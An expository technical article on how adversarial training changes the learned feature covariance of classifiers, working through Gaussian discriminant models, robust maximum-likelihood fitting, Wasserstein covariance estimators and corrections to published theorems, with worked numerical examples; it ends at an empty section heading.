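# Feature covariance in robust and standard classifiers, from Gaussian models to deep networks

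## Standard classifiers, robust classifiers and three meanings of feature covariance

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and returns a label, such as "cat" or "dog". In machine learning, a training program adjusts the function until it labels a large set of examples correctly. Even when the resulting classifier is very accurate, someone who knows how it works can often change the label it gives a photograph by making a change to the photograph that is too small to see. This change is an *adversarial perturbation*, and the person or, more often, the software that makes it is the *adversary*.

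A *standard classifier* is trained only for accuracy on unaltered inputs. A *robust classifier* is trained to label inputs correctly even after an adversary has changed each one within a set limit. The two depend on different patterns in the same data, and the robust one is usually somewhat less accurate on unaltered inputs. Covariance, which describes how much the inputs vary in each direction and which of their variations go together, explains part of this. The theory starts with a problem that can be solved by hand, which is telling apart two bell-shaped clouds of points.

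### Features and their covariance

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a *feature* as any function that turns an input into a single number. The brightness of one pixel is a feature, and so is a score for how furry an animal looks. In the two-cloud problem, the features are the coordinates of a point or weighted sums of them.

The *variance* of a feature is its average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The *covariance* of two features is the average product of their deviations from their means, so it is positive when they tend to rise together and zero when they are uncorrelated. A *covariance matrix* has the variance of each feature on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features elsewhere.

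Every cloud of points has perpendicular *principal directions* along which its variations are uncorrelated. For a two-dimensional elliptical cloud, these are the long and short axes. The variances along the principal directions are the *eigenvalues* of the covariance matrix, and listed in order of size they form its *spectrum*. The *condition number*, κ, is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, and it equals 1 for a perfectly round cloud. A quiet direction is one with little variance.

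### The best standard classifier for two Gaussians

A label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given the label, the input x follows a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and covariance Σ\*, written N(yμ, Σ\*). The two classes therefore have the same shape but are centered at μ and −μ. The true covariance Σ\* describes the spread within each class but not the gap between the classes.

With no adversary, the best guess is whichever label makes the observed x more probable. Suppose first that the coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances σᵢ². The Gaussian density contains the factor exp(−(xᵢ − μᵢ)²/2σᵢ²) for each coordinate under label +1, and the same with +μᵢ under label −1. Take the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities. Each coordinate then contributes

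[(xᵢ + μᵢ)² − (xᵢ − μᵢ)²] / 2σᵢ² = 2xᵢμᵢ/σᵢ².

The squared terms in xᵢ cancel because both clouds have the same shape, and what remains is a weighted sum of the coordinates. The best guess is +1 when that sum is positive. With correlated coordinates the same division happens along the principal directions, and the rule becomes

sign(xᵀΣ\*⁻¹μ),

where Σ\*⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix and xᵀw stands for the weighted sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … Statisticians know this rule as linear discriminant analysis, and it goes back to Ronald Fisher in 1936. When one class is more common than the other, the weights do not change. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, give the general form, which only adds a constant, half the logarithm of the ratio of the class frequencies.

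The weight on a coordinate is its mean divided by its variance, so halving the standard deviation quadruples the weight. This makes statistical sense because a small difference between the classes is good evidence when the coordinate otherwise varies little. But it also means a coordinate with very low variance can get a very large weight.

A two-feature example makes this concrete. Let μ = (1, 0.3), and let the coordinates be uncorrelated with variances 1 and 0.01. The first has a wide gap between the classes and a lot of noise, the second a narrow gap and hardly any (its standard deviation is 0.1). The standard weights are

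(1/1, 0.3/0.01) = (1, 30).

Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that a classifier labels correctly, depends here on a single number, the *Mahalanobis distance* between the two class means. This is ordinary distance after rescaling every principal direction by its standard deviation:

√((a − b)ᵀΣ\*⁻¹(a − b)) for points a and b.

The class means differ by 2 in the first coordinate, which is 2 standard deviations, and by 0.6 in the second, which is 6 standard deviations. By Pythagoras, the Mahalanobis distance between them is √(4 + 36) ≈ 6.32. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) treats this distance as the problem's signal-to-noise ratio, because the best achievable clean accuracy is Φ of half the distance, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Here that accuracy is Φ(3.16),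 or about 99.9%.

### The adversary and adversarial training

A norm measures the size of the adversary's perturbation δ. The *ℓ2 norm* is its ordinary length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). The *ℓ∞ norm* is the largest change to any one coordinate, so an ℓ∞ limit on an image lets every pixel change by up to that limit at once. The *perturbation budget* ε is the largest norm allowed, and *robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly after the worst perturbation within the budget. Unless another norm is stated, ‖·‖ means ℓ2.

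*Adversarial training* builds the adversary into the training objective. Standard training picks the classifier's parameters θ to minimise the average loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. Adversarial training solves a min-max problem instead:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ].

The inner maximum finds the permitted change to each example that most increases the loss under the current parameters, and the outer minimum adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so researchers usually approximate it with projected gradient descent, which takes small steps that increase the loss and pulls the result back inside the budget whenever it leaves. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) used at least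 ten such steps per example and noted that a stronger attack might do more damage. Robust accuracy figures for deep networks are therefore usually upper bounds on the true robust accuracy.

### Robust accuracy of a linear classifier

The worst attack on a linear classifier has an exact formula. Consider the rule sign(wᵀx), with any weights w, and an input x of class +1. The adversary adds a perturbation δ of length at most ε to make the score wᵀ(x + δ) as low as possible. The score falls most when δ points directly against w and has length ε, that is, when δ = −εw/‖w‖. The score then drops by ε‖w‖, so the classifier still labels the input correctly exactly when wᵀx > ε‖w‖.

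A weighted sum of Gaussian coordinates is itself Gaussian, and here wᵀx has mean wᵀμ and variance wᵀΣ\*w. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation leaves a standard normal variable, which must exceed −(wᵀμ − ε‖w‖)/√(wᵀΣ\*w). The bell curve is symmetric, and class −1 is a mirror image of class +1, so

robust accuracy = Φ( (wᵀμ − ε‖w‖) / √(wᵀΣ\*w) ).

Bhagoji and colleagues carry out this derivation for any norm, replacing ‖w‖ with the *dual norm* of w, which is the largest change in score that a perturbation of size 1 can cause. For an ℓ2 budget, the dual norm is again the ℓ2 norm. For an ℓ∞ budget, the adversary moves every coordinate by ε in the harmful direction, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues use this ℓ∞ form. Setting ε = 0 gives clean accuracy.

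Now put in the standard weights (1, 30) and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The mean score is 1 × 1 + 30 × 0.3 = 10. The variance of the score is 1 × 1 + 900 × 0.01 = 10, so its standard deviation is 3.16. The length of w is √901 ≈ 30.02, and the attack takes away 15.01. Clean accuracy is Φ(10/3.16) = Φ(3.16), the 99.9% found above, and robust accuracy is Φ((10 − 15.01)/3.16) = Φ(−1.58), or about 5.7%. That is far worse than a coin toss. Here is how the standard classifier compares with classifiers that look at one coordinate only:

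| Classifier | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (ℓ2 budget 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate only | (1, 0) | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| Second coordinate only | (0, 1) | 99.87% | 2.3% |
| Standard | (1, 30) | 99.92% | 5.7% |

The standard classifier gets almost all of its clean accuracy from the low-variance second coordinate, which also makes it vulnerable to perturbations. The worst perturbation moves the first coordinate by about 0.02 and the second by almost the full budget of 0.5, more than enough to move a typical point's second coordinate from 0.3 to below zero. Robust accuracy falls to 50% at a budget of 10/30.02, or about 0.33, whereas a classifier that used only the first coordinate would fall to 50% at a budget of 1. Robust training shifts weight back towards the noisier first coordinate, by an amount that depends on the exact objective.

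In Mahalanobis distance, a step of 0.5 is half a unit along the first coordinate and five units along the second, but both steps use the same amount of the adversary's budget. This is why the Mahalanobis distance between the class means determines the best clean accuracy but not the best robust accuracy. Dan and colleagues give an example with d uncorrelated coordinates, all of variance 1, and an ℓ∞ budget of 6/√d. In one version, every coordinate of μ equals 6/√d. In the other, a single coordinate equals 6 and the rest are zero. The Mahalanobis distance between the classes is 12 in both. With the spread-out mean, the adversary can cancel every coordinate of μ and make the two class distributions identical, so no classifier can beat guessing. With the concentrated mean and 10,000 coordinates, the budget is only 0.06 while the nonzero coordinate of μ is 6, and the best robust error stays below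 one in a million.

### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues put the contrast between the two coordinates into definitions that apply to any feature, linear or not. They first shift and scale each feature f so that over the whole data set, with both classes together, it has mean zero and variance one. Then, with E for the average over the data:

- f is *ρ-useful*, for some ρ > 0, if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ. The feature correlates with the label.
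- f is *γ-robustly useful*, for some γ > 0, if E[min over permitted δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ. The correlation survives the worst perturbation of each input.
- f is a *useful non-robust feature* if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

Minimising the loss on unaltered data favours neither robust nor non-robust features, because any correlation with the label helps lower the loss.

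Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows that the robust usefulness of a linear feature equals its ordinary usefulness minus ε‖w‖\*/σ, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights and σ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum over both classes. In the two-feature example, the first coordinate has variance 1 + 1² = 2 over both classes, so its usefulness is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. Under attack this drops to (1 − 0.5)/√2 ≈ 0.35, so the coordinate is robustly useful. The second coordinate has variance 0.01 + 0.3² = 0.1. Its usefulness is 0.95, higher than that of the first, but under attack it drops to (0.3 − 0.5)/√0.1 ≈ −0.63, so the adversary can make this coordinate point to the wrong class.

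The definition has a flaw, which Goh also found. A feature can count as useful and non-robust merely because it mixes a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. We can add to the example a third coordinate, x₃, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.01 in both classes, so that it carries no information about the label. The feature x₁ + 10x₃ is nearly as useful as x₁ alone (0.705 against 0.707). But its mean is only 1, and an attack of size 0.5 lowers it by about 5, so the definition counts it as a useful non-robust feature. In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that their framework allows this, but argued that their image experiments rule it out as an explanation of what they observed.

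The example is also simpler than real data in one respect. When Goh plotted the principal directions of photographs of trucks and frogs, the less robust directions were also less useful, and no single direction stood out as both useful and fragile. Combining many weak, fragile directions did produce such a feature, so the example's second coordinate is best read as representing a combination of directions.

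### Three things that "learned feature covariance" can mean

The phrase "the covariance a classifier learns" is ambiguous, and the literature on robustness uses at least three different quantities that fit it.

The *fitted covariance* is a model parameter. In the setup of Ilyas and colleagues, a learner chooses the mean μ and covariance Σ that make the training data most probable under a Gaussian model, then classifies with sign(xᵀΣ⁻¹μ). The learner recovers Σ\* from unlimited unaltered data, but arrives at a different matrix, Σ_r, if an adversary perturbs the data during fitting.

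Most classifiers have no such parameter. A linear classifier from logistic regression, for example, is only a list of weights. Its *effective covariance* is the covariance matrix for which those weights would be the standard solution, meaning the A for which w is proportional to A⁻¹μ. In the two-feature example, weights of (1, 3) would be right for variances of 1 and 0.1, so the classifier treats the low-variance coordinate as if its variance were ten times the true value. Multiplying A by a constant does not change the classifier, and many matrices with non-zero covariances fit the same weights, so the effective covariance is definite only after one fixes the scale and the principal directions (here, the first variance at 1 and the coordinate axes). If a Gaussian model has learned the true mean and classifies by its own fitted covariance, that fitted covariance is also an effective covariance.

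*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) describes a deep classifier as a sequence of non-linear transformations, or layers, followed by a final stage that acts on their output. A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for a given input, and the *activation covariance* is the covariance of these numbers over many inputs. Ilyas and colleagues use the activations of the next-to-last layer as the network's features because the last step is a linear classifier on top of them. Activation covariance can be measured on any network. It describes what the network does to the data, whereas an effective covariance describes data for which the classifier would be optimal.

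These quantities can move in opposite directions. Suppose a network's hidden layer multiplies each coordinate by its weight and its last step adds the results. With the standard weights (1, 30), the effective variances are 1 and 0.01, and the activation variances within a class are 1 and 900 × 0.01 = 9. Changing the weights to (1, 3) raises the second coordinate's effective variance from 0.01 to 0.1 but lowers its activation variance from 9 to 0.09. The effective covariance becomes more even (its condition number κ falls from 100 to 10), while the activation covariance becomes slightly less even (κ rises from 9 to about 11).

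A network's decisions also do not determine its activation covariance. If the hidden layer passes the coordinates through unchanged and the last step applies the weights (1, 30), every input gets the same label as before, but the activation variances are 1 and 0.01 instead of 1 and 9. A theorem about the effective covariance of a robust linear classifier therefore does not predict the activation spectrum of a robust deep network without further assumptions about the layers.

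## Robust maximum likelihood on two Gaussians

*Maximum likelihood* estimation chooses the mean and covariance that make the training data most probable. Ilyas and colleagues worked out how these estimates change when an adversary moves every sample within an ℓ2 budget. The fitted mean stays at its true value, but the fitted covariance gets closer to a multiple of the identity matrix I, the covariance of a perfectly round cloud of points.

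The two-class problem reduces to fitting a single Gaussian. Multiplying each sample by its label puts class −1 on top of class +1, and the ℓ2 budget is the same in every direction, so the adversary loses nothing by this. From here on, then, x follows N(μ\*, Σ\*), with asterisks on the true parameters and none on the fitted ones. The loss on one sample is its negative log-likelihood,

ℓ(x; μ, Σ) = ½ log det Σ + ½ (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) + a constant.

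The determinant, det Σ, is the product of the variances along the principal directions, so the first term penalises a wide fitted cloud. The second is half the squared Mahalanobis distance from the sample to the fitted mean, and it penalises a cloud too narrow to cover the sample. The robust learner puts this loss into the min-max problem of adversarial training:

minimise over μ and Σ the average over x of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ; μ, Σ) ].

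### The worst perturbation of one sample

Only the second term of the loss depends on δ. With v = x − μ, the adversary maximises (v + δ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(v + δ), which means pushing the sample as far as possible from its own class mean in Mahalanobis distance. This always takes the whole budget, so ‖δ‖ = ε. At a maximum under that constraint, the gradient of the objective is a multiple λ of the gradient of the constraint:

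Σ⁻¹(v + δ) = λδ.

Multiplying by Σ and collecting the terms in δ gives (λΣ − I)δ = v, and so

δ = (λΣ − I)⁻¹(x − μ).

The budget determines λ, and a smaller budget means a larger λ. Along a principal direction with fitted variance σ², the sample moves by its deviation from the mean divided by λσ² − 1. This divisor is positive in every direction at the true maximum, and it is smallest where the variance is smallest.

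In the two-feature example (means 1 and 0.3, variances 1 and 0.01), a sample one standard deviation from the mean in both coordinates has v = (1, 0.1). With a budget of 0.5, λ is about 120 and the perturbation is about (0.008, 0.5), so almost all of the budget goes to the low-variance coordinate.

*Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (Pope, Balaji and Feizi, 2019) derives the same perturbation for a different purpose. A flow-based generative model turns normally distributed noise into data through an invertible function, and when that function is linear, the model is a Gaussian. The paper also covers samples exactly at the mean, where v = 0 and the formula breaks down. The best attack on such a sample is a step of length ε along the direction of lowest variance.

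### Why unequal variances make a model vulnerable

Theorem 1 of Ilyas and colleagues gives the damage an adversary can do to the standard model, which has learned μ\* and Σ\* exactly. To get a closed formula, they replace the hard limit on the perturbation's size with a penalty. The printed theorem gives this penalty as C‖δ‖, which cannot be right. The loss grows with the square of the perturbation's length, so for a large enough perturbation it would exceed any penalty proportional to that length. The proof uses δ = (CΣ\* − I)⁻¹v, the adversary's best response to a penalty of ½C‖δ‖². The theorem holds with that penalty, provided C is larger than one divided by the smallest variance.

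Along a direction with true variance σ², the attack multiplies a sample's deviation by 1 + 1/(Cσ² − 1). The squared deviation divided by σ² averages 1 before the attack, so this direction adds

(1 + 1/(Cσ² − 1))² − 1

to the loss, leaving out the factor of ½. Summing over all d directions gives the theorem's formula, tr[(I + (CΣ\* − I)⁻¹)²] − d, where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal of a matrix.

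Each term is a convex function of the variance σ² and rises ever more steeply as σ² falls towards 1/C. For a fixed total variance, the sum is therefore lowest when all the variances are equal. In the example, with C = 200, the high-variance coordinate adds 0.01 and the low-variance one adds 3. If both had variance 0.505, the total variance would be the same, but together they would add only 0.04, about 75 times less.

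Ilyas and colleagues describe this as a misalignment between two metrics, the model's Mahalanobis distance and the Euclidean length used to measure the adversary's perturbation. When all the variances are equal, the two metrics differ only by a constant factor, and no direction gives the adversary an unusually large effect for a perturbation of a given length.

### Replacing the adversary with a linear one

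The robust learner's own problem is harder, because λ differs from sample to sample. Ilyas and colleagues replace it with a similar problem in which the adversary chooses one diagonal matrix M for the whole data set and moves every sample from x to x + M(x − μ). The budget now applies on average:

E‖M(x − μ)‖² = ε².

The same Lagrange argument gives M = (λΣ − I)⁻¹, with a single λ for all samples. This adversary stretches the samples about their mean, moving distant ones a long way and nearby ones hardly at all. In high dimensions most samples lie at nearly the same distance from the mean, so Ilyas and colleagues argue that the average and per-sample budgets become equivalent as the dimension grows.

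The learner must still minimize a maximum, and Danskin's theorem (1967) makes this tractable. Suppose g(θ) is the maximum of f(θ, M) over all M in a closed and bounded set, where f is smooth and convex in θ for each M. To find a downhill direction for g, one can compute the worst M at the current θ, hold it fixed, and differentiate f with respect to θ. Adversarial training takes its steps in the same way, which is why Ilyas and colleagues can claim that it reaches the robust solution.

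The theorem requires convexity, but the Gaussian loss is not convex in μ and Σ. The proof therefore uses Σ⁻¹ and Σ⁻¹μ as the unknowns, which makes the loss convex. A point where the gradient, taken with the worst M held fixed, is zero is then a global minimum.

### The robust covariance

At the solution, M is the worst-case stretch for Σ_r, and Σ_r is the best fit to the data stretched by M. Stretching the data about its mean does not move the mean, so μ = μ\*. The stretch multiplies each standard deviation by one plus the matching entry of M, so Σ_r = (I + M)²Σ\*.

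Along one principal direction, let σ\* be the true standard deviation and σ_r the fitted one. The entry of M is 1/(λσ_r² − 1), and one plus this entry is λσ_r²/(λσ_r² − 1). Therefore

σ_r = σ\* · λσ_r² / (λσ_r² − 1).

Dividing by σ_r and clearing the fraction gives λσ_r² − 1 = λσ\*σ_r, or

σ_r² − σ\*σ_r − 1/λ = 0.

The positive root is

σ_r = (σ\* + √(σ\*² + 4/λ)) / 2.

Squaring it gives the fitted variance, σ\*²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ\*²/λ + σ\*⁴/4). Written for all directions at once, this is Theorem 2:

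Σ_r = ½Σ\* + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ\* + ¼Σ\*² ).

In terms of standard deviations, the quadratic becomes σ_r − σ\* = 1/(λσ_r), so every standard deviation grows, and the smallest grow most. When the budget is very small, the increase is roughly proportional to 1/σ\*. When it is very large, every fitted standard deviation approaches ε/√d regardless of its true value, and the classifier's weights become proportional to μ.

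The budget simplifies too. Since 1 + Mᵢ = σ_r,i/σ\*ᵢ in direction i, the typical displacement Mᵢσ\*ᵢ is σ_r,i − σ\*ᵢ, and the average budget turns into

Σᵢ (σ_r,i − σ\*ᵢ)² = ε²,

where the Σ on the left is a sum over directions. The left side is a squared *Wasserstein distance*. The type-2 Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the square root of the smallest average squared distance over which one must move the points of the first to produce the second. For two Gaussians with the same mean and the same principal directions, its square is exactly this sum. The linear adversary thus turns the data into another Gaussian at Wasserstein distance ε, and the learner fits that Gaussian.

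The adversary produces the Gaussian whose covariance has the largest determinant among those it can reach with these principal directions. Maximising the sum of log σ_r,i subject to the budget gives 1/σ_r,i = λ(σ_r,i − σ\*ᵢ), the same quadratic as before. Widening a narrow direction increases the cloud's volume by a larger factor than widening a broad one by the same amount, so the adversary uses most of its budget on the narrow directions.

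In the example, the true standard deviations are 1 and 0.1. A budget of 0.5 gives λ ≈ 3.97 and fitted standard deviations of about 1.21 and 0.55. These are increases of 0.21 and 0.45, whose squares add up to about 0.25, the square of the budget. The fitted variances are about 1.46 and 0.31, and the condition number κ falls from 100 to about 4.75. Dividing the means by the fitted variances gives weights of about (0.68, 0.98), so the low-variance coordinate has 1.4 times the weight of the high-variance one, down from 30 times.

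The robust-accuracy formula for linear classifiers gives this rule 92.1% clean accuracy and 70.9% robust accuracy, compared with only 5.7% robust accuracy for the standard classifier. This rule also has higher clean and robust accuracy than the rule that uses only the first coordinate. The quiet coordinate therefore still carries useful information under attack, as long as its weight is moderate.

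Ilyas and colleagues interpret the result as a *prior*, a preference among features that exists before any data are seen. Training against an ℓ2 adversary favours features that respond to Euclidean distance, and the size of the adversary's budget determines how far this preference overrides the data.

### Gradients and the direction between the classes

The gradient of a classifier's score with respect to its input is the direction in which a small change raises the score fastest. Earlier work had found that in robust image classifiers this gradient looks more meaningful to people. Theorem 3 offers an explanation within the Gaussian model. The gradient of a linear classifier points along its weights, Σ⁻¹μ, and the theorem compares that direction with μ, which points from one class to the other. The cosine of the angle between them is

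μᵀΣ⁻¹μ / (‖μ‖ · ‖Σ⁻¹μ‖),

and a cosine of 1 means perfect alignment.

For a given Σ, the least favourable μ lies in the plane of the loudest and quietest directions, with variances a and b. Let p be the share of ‖μ‖² in the loud direction. The cosine is then (p/a + (1 − p)/b) / √(p/a² + (1 − p)/b²), and it is lowest at p = a/(a + b), where it equals

2√κ / (1 + κ), with κ = a/b.

This value rises to 1 as κ falls to 1, so to prove the theorem it is enough to show that Σ_r has a smaller condition number than Σ\*. Ilyas and colleagues show this with a chain of inequalities about sums of matrices. It follows more directly from the formula for σ_r, because adding the same 4/λ under both square roots brings the ratio of the largest to the smallest fitted standard deviation closer to 1.

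In the example, the worst-case cosine rises from 0.20 to 0.76, so the largest possible angle falls from about 79 to 41 degrees. For the example's actual mean, (1, 0.3), the angle falls from 71 to 38 degrees.

The theorem is stronger than Ilyas and colleagues claim. They compare only the worst cases, but robust fitting makes no μ less well aligned, and it improves alignment for every μ that is spread over directions of different variance. The squared cosine is the squared average of 1/σ² divided by the average of 1/σ⁴, with both averages weighted by the squared components of μ, so it depends only on how unequal the values of 1/σ² are relative to their average. Robust fitting keeps these values in the same order and shrinks the larger ones by larger factors, which makes them more equal for every choice of weights and so raises the cosine. However, using the theorem to explain why people find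 robust gradients meaningful assumes that "meaningful" means pointing from one class mean to the other.

### The same estimator in statistics

Nguyen, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2018) had already derived this covariance in *Distributionally Robust Inverse Covariance Estimation*, to handle small samples rather than adversaries. A linear discriminant uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, called the *precision matrix*. When there are fewer samples than dimensions, the sample covariance has zero variance in some directions, so it has no inverse. They chose the precision matrix that minimises the worst-case Gaussian loss over every Gaussian within Wasserstein distance ρ of the one fitted to the sample.

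Replacing the sample covariance with the true covariance in this problem and setting ρ = ε gives the relaxed problem that Ilyas and colleagues solve. The formula for σ_r gives a direction with σ\* = 0 a fitted standard deviation of 1/√λ, so the fitted covariance is invertible even when the original matrix is singular. Nguyen and colleagues proved that the estimator keeps the principal directions of the sample covariance and the order of its eigenvalues, and that the estimator's condition number falls towards 1 as the radius grows.

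Their proof also justifies an assumption in Theorem 2. Ilyas and colleagues choose coordinates in which Σ\* is diagonal, which loses no generality, but they then allow only diagonal matrices for the fitted covariance. This assumes that robust training does not change the principal directions. Nguyen and colleagues show that the assumption is unnecessary, because the unrestricted problem has a solution with the original principal directions. The same conclusion follows from symmetry if the solution is unique. Flipping the sign of one coordinate changes neither the distribution of the centred data nor the ℓ2 budget, so it must leave the solution unchanged. But the flip would reverse any correlation between that coordinate and the others, so those correlations must be zero.

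Xie (2026), in *Adversarially Perturbed Precision Matrix Estimation*, returns to an adversary with a separate budget for every sample. Xie assumes a mean of zero and minimises the average worst-case loss over the observed data. Xie presents the paper as the first to base precision matrix estimation on adversarial training, but the objective differs from the one Ilyas and colleagues wrote down in 2019, before they relaxed it, only in the known mean and the finite sample.

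Xie's main theorem for ℓ2 perturbations declares the estimator equivalent to that of Nguyen and colleagues when the two budgets are equal. The proof has a gap. It begins correctly by giving each sample its own multiplier λ, then uses one λ for all samples, and this replaces the budget per sample with an average budget. One dimension is enough to show the difference. For data with mean zero and standard deviation σ, an adversary with budget ε per sample moves every point outwards by ε, and the fitted variance is

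E(|x| + ε)² = σ² + 2εσ√(2/π) + ε².

The Wasserstein estimator gives a variance of (σ + ε)² = σ² + 2εσ + ε². With σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, this is 2.25, compared with 2.05 when the budget applies to each sample separately. The same discrepancy appears in Xie's expansion for small budgets, whose leading term uses the average length of Σ⁻¹x. An average budget would produce the root-mean-square length instead. So the theorem holds for an adversary with an average budget, who can perturb some samples more than others, as in Theorem 2.

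Xie also worked out how the budget should scale with the number of samples n. If the budget shrinks faster than 1/√n, the bias from the perturbation is negligible compared with the sampling error. If it shrinks at that rate, the two are of the same order, and if it shrinks more slowly, the bias dominates. Xie concludes that accuracy and perturbation need not conflict in the first case. That is correct for estimation, where the perturbation is used to stabilise the fit, but it is of little help in defending a classifier against an adversary whose budget does not depend on n.

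For an ℓ∞ adversary the inner maximisation is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known. Xie therefore minimises an upper bound on the loss. The bound penalises the absolute entries of the precision matrix, more heavily for variables with larger typical values. This penalty sets many off-diagonal entries to exactly zero, whereas the ℓ2 adversary leaves the principal directions unchanged.

Xie tested this version in a linear discriminant that used gene activity from 72 patients to distinguish two kinds of leukaemia. It was more accurate than a discriminant using a standard sparse estimator at all five numbers of genes tested, but only by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points (94.4% against 93.9% with 50 genes). The experiment measured accuracy on unaltered data, so it is evidence that the method helps stabilise estimates, but not that the resulting classifier withstands attack.

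Whether a robust covariance is larger than the original depends on the loss. Yue, Rychener and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Unification of Distributionally Robust Covariance Estimators*, minimised the worst-case squared error of the covariance matrix itself, and their estimators shrink every eigenvalue towards zero. The worst case under their objective is data less spread out than expected, whereas under a Gaussian likelihood it is data more spread out. They prove that their estimators still improve the condition number for a family of distances that includes the Wasserstein distance.

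With a Wasserstein radius of 0.5, their objective applied to the example's true covariance gives variances of about 0.25 and 0.009 and a condition number of about 27. The likelihood gave variances of 1.46 and 0.31 and a condition number of 4.75. A classifier depends only on the ratios between the fitted variances, so it is affected by the tendency of both objectives towards equal variances but not by their difference in overall size.

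### How exact the theorem is

Replacing the per-sample budget with an average budget is a poor approximation in two dimensions. In the example, the linear adversary multiplies every deviation in the quiet coordinate by about 5.5. A sample two standard deviations (0.2) from the mean in that coordinate moves by 0.91, nearly twice the nominal budget, while a sample at the mean does not move. The fitted variances of 1.46 and 0.31 solve the relaxed problem exactly but the original one only approximately. The accuracies are still correct for the weights these variances give, because the accuracy formula applies the budget of 0.5 to each sample.

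The size of the error is easy to calculate when all the true variances are equal, and Pope and colleagues supply the exact answer for that case. The worst perturbation moves each sample straight outwards by ε. Refitting the Gaussian to the perturbed samples leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies the variance by a constant. In n dimensions, with z a standard normal vector, the new variance is

σ² + 2σε·E‖z‖/n + ε²/n.

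Their formula multiplies σ² by 1 + α, with α = 2ε·E‖z‖/n + ε²/n, which agrees with the exact answer if ε is measured in units of σ. The relaxation in Theorem 2 raises each standard deviation by ε/√n, which gives σ² + 2σε/√n + ε²/n. The two differ only in the middle term, where the exact answer has E‖z‖ and the relaxation has √n. The exact term is 11% smaller in two dimensions and 2.5% smaller in ten, and the gap then shrinks roughly as 1/(4n). Ilyas and colleagues write that the relaxation becomes exact exponentially fast. The chance that a sample's distance from the mean differs from its typical value by a given percentage does fall exponentially, but the error in the fitted variance shrinks more slowly.

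Pope and colleagues multiplied the variance by 1 + α again at each round of training, which gives σ²(1 + α)^m after m rounds. The variance grows without limit because each round perturbs samples that earlier rounds already perturbed. Standard adversarial training perturbs the original samples in each round, so for a spherical Gaussian the fitted variance would stop changing after the first round.

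The calculation shows a trade-off in likelihood. The drop in log-likelihood that an attack causes shrinks by a factor of (1 + α)^m, while the average log-likelihood of unaltered samples falls by (n/2)[m log(1 + α) + (1 + α)^−m − 1]. Neither change affects any label, so robust likelihood training alters a Gaussian classifier only when the variances are unequal.

Theorem 2 also covers only budgets below some unspecified ε₀, a restriction that comes from the proof rather than the problem. The proof uses it to exclude other values of λ that satisfy the budget equation but would help the learner by pulling samples towards the mean in some directions. The proof guarantees only that ε₀ is at least the smallest true standard deviation, which is 0.1 in the example, so a budget of 0.5 lies outside the guarantee. The formula for σ_r makes the restriction unnecessary. Since λσ_r² − 1 = λσ\*σ_r, which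 is positive, the solution pushes samples away from the mean in every direction, whatever the budget. And Σᵢ(σ_r,i − σ\*ᵢ)² falls steadily from infinity to zero as λ increases, so each budget has exactly one λ.

The theorem's bounds on λ also contain a mistake. The definition of the linear adversary sets its average squared displacement to ε², but the derivation of the bounds sets it to ε. As printed, the bounds make λ grow like 1/√ε as ε shrinks. The correct rate is 1/ε, which follows from the approximation σ_r − σ\* ≈ 1/(λσ\*). The formula for Σ_r is unaffected.

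### Likelihood and classification error

A more serious limitation is the objective. The adversary in this theory makes a sample less probable under its own class, rather than trying to make the classifier mislabel it. If a sample of class +1 has a quiet coordinate of 0.4, slightly above the mean of 0.3, the adversary pushes it further up, away from class −1, which makes the sample easier to classify. Roughly half of the adversary's moves in that coordinate are harmless in this way.

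For the same reason, Σ_r does not depend on μ. The theory gives the same fitted covariance whether the classes are far apart along the quiet direction or coincide there. The example shows what this costs. In the table, each row measures robust accuracy at its own budget:

| Budget ε | Fitted variances | κ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy of the standard classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
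| 0.1 | 1.04 and 0.039 | 26 | 99.6% | 97.8% | 98.7% |
| 0.25 | 1.16 and 0.115 | 10 | 96.6% | 85.6% | 78.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.46 and 0.307 | 4.75 | 92.1% | 70.9% | 5.7% |

At a budget of 0.1, the robust likelihood fit produces a classifier that is worse than the standard one both on clean inputs and under attack. The attack can move the quiet coordinate by only one standard deviation, while its mean lies three standard deviations from zero, so the coordinate remains reliable and should keep most of its original weight. But the likelihood fit cuts its weight relative to the loud coordinate from 30 to about 8. At the two larger budgets, the quiet coordinate is unreliable, and reducing its weight helps.

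Ilyas and colleagues note that robust training can reduce clean accuracy in this model, but they also give a two-dimensional example where it does not. Many boundaries in that example separate the classes perfectly. Standard training finds an accurate boundary that relies on a fragile second feature, while robust training ignores that feature and finds a boundary that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

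For two Gaussians, directly maximising robust accuracy gives the matrix Σ\* + τI, which differs from Σ_r. The number τ depends on the distance between the classes as well as the budget.

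## The most robust linear classifier for two Gaussians

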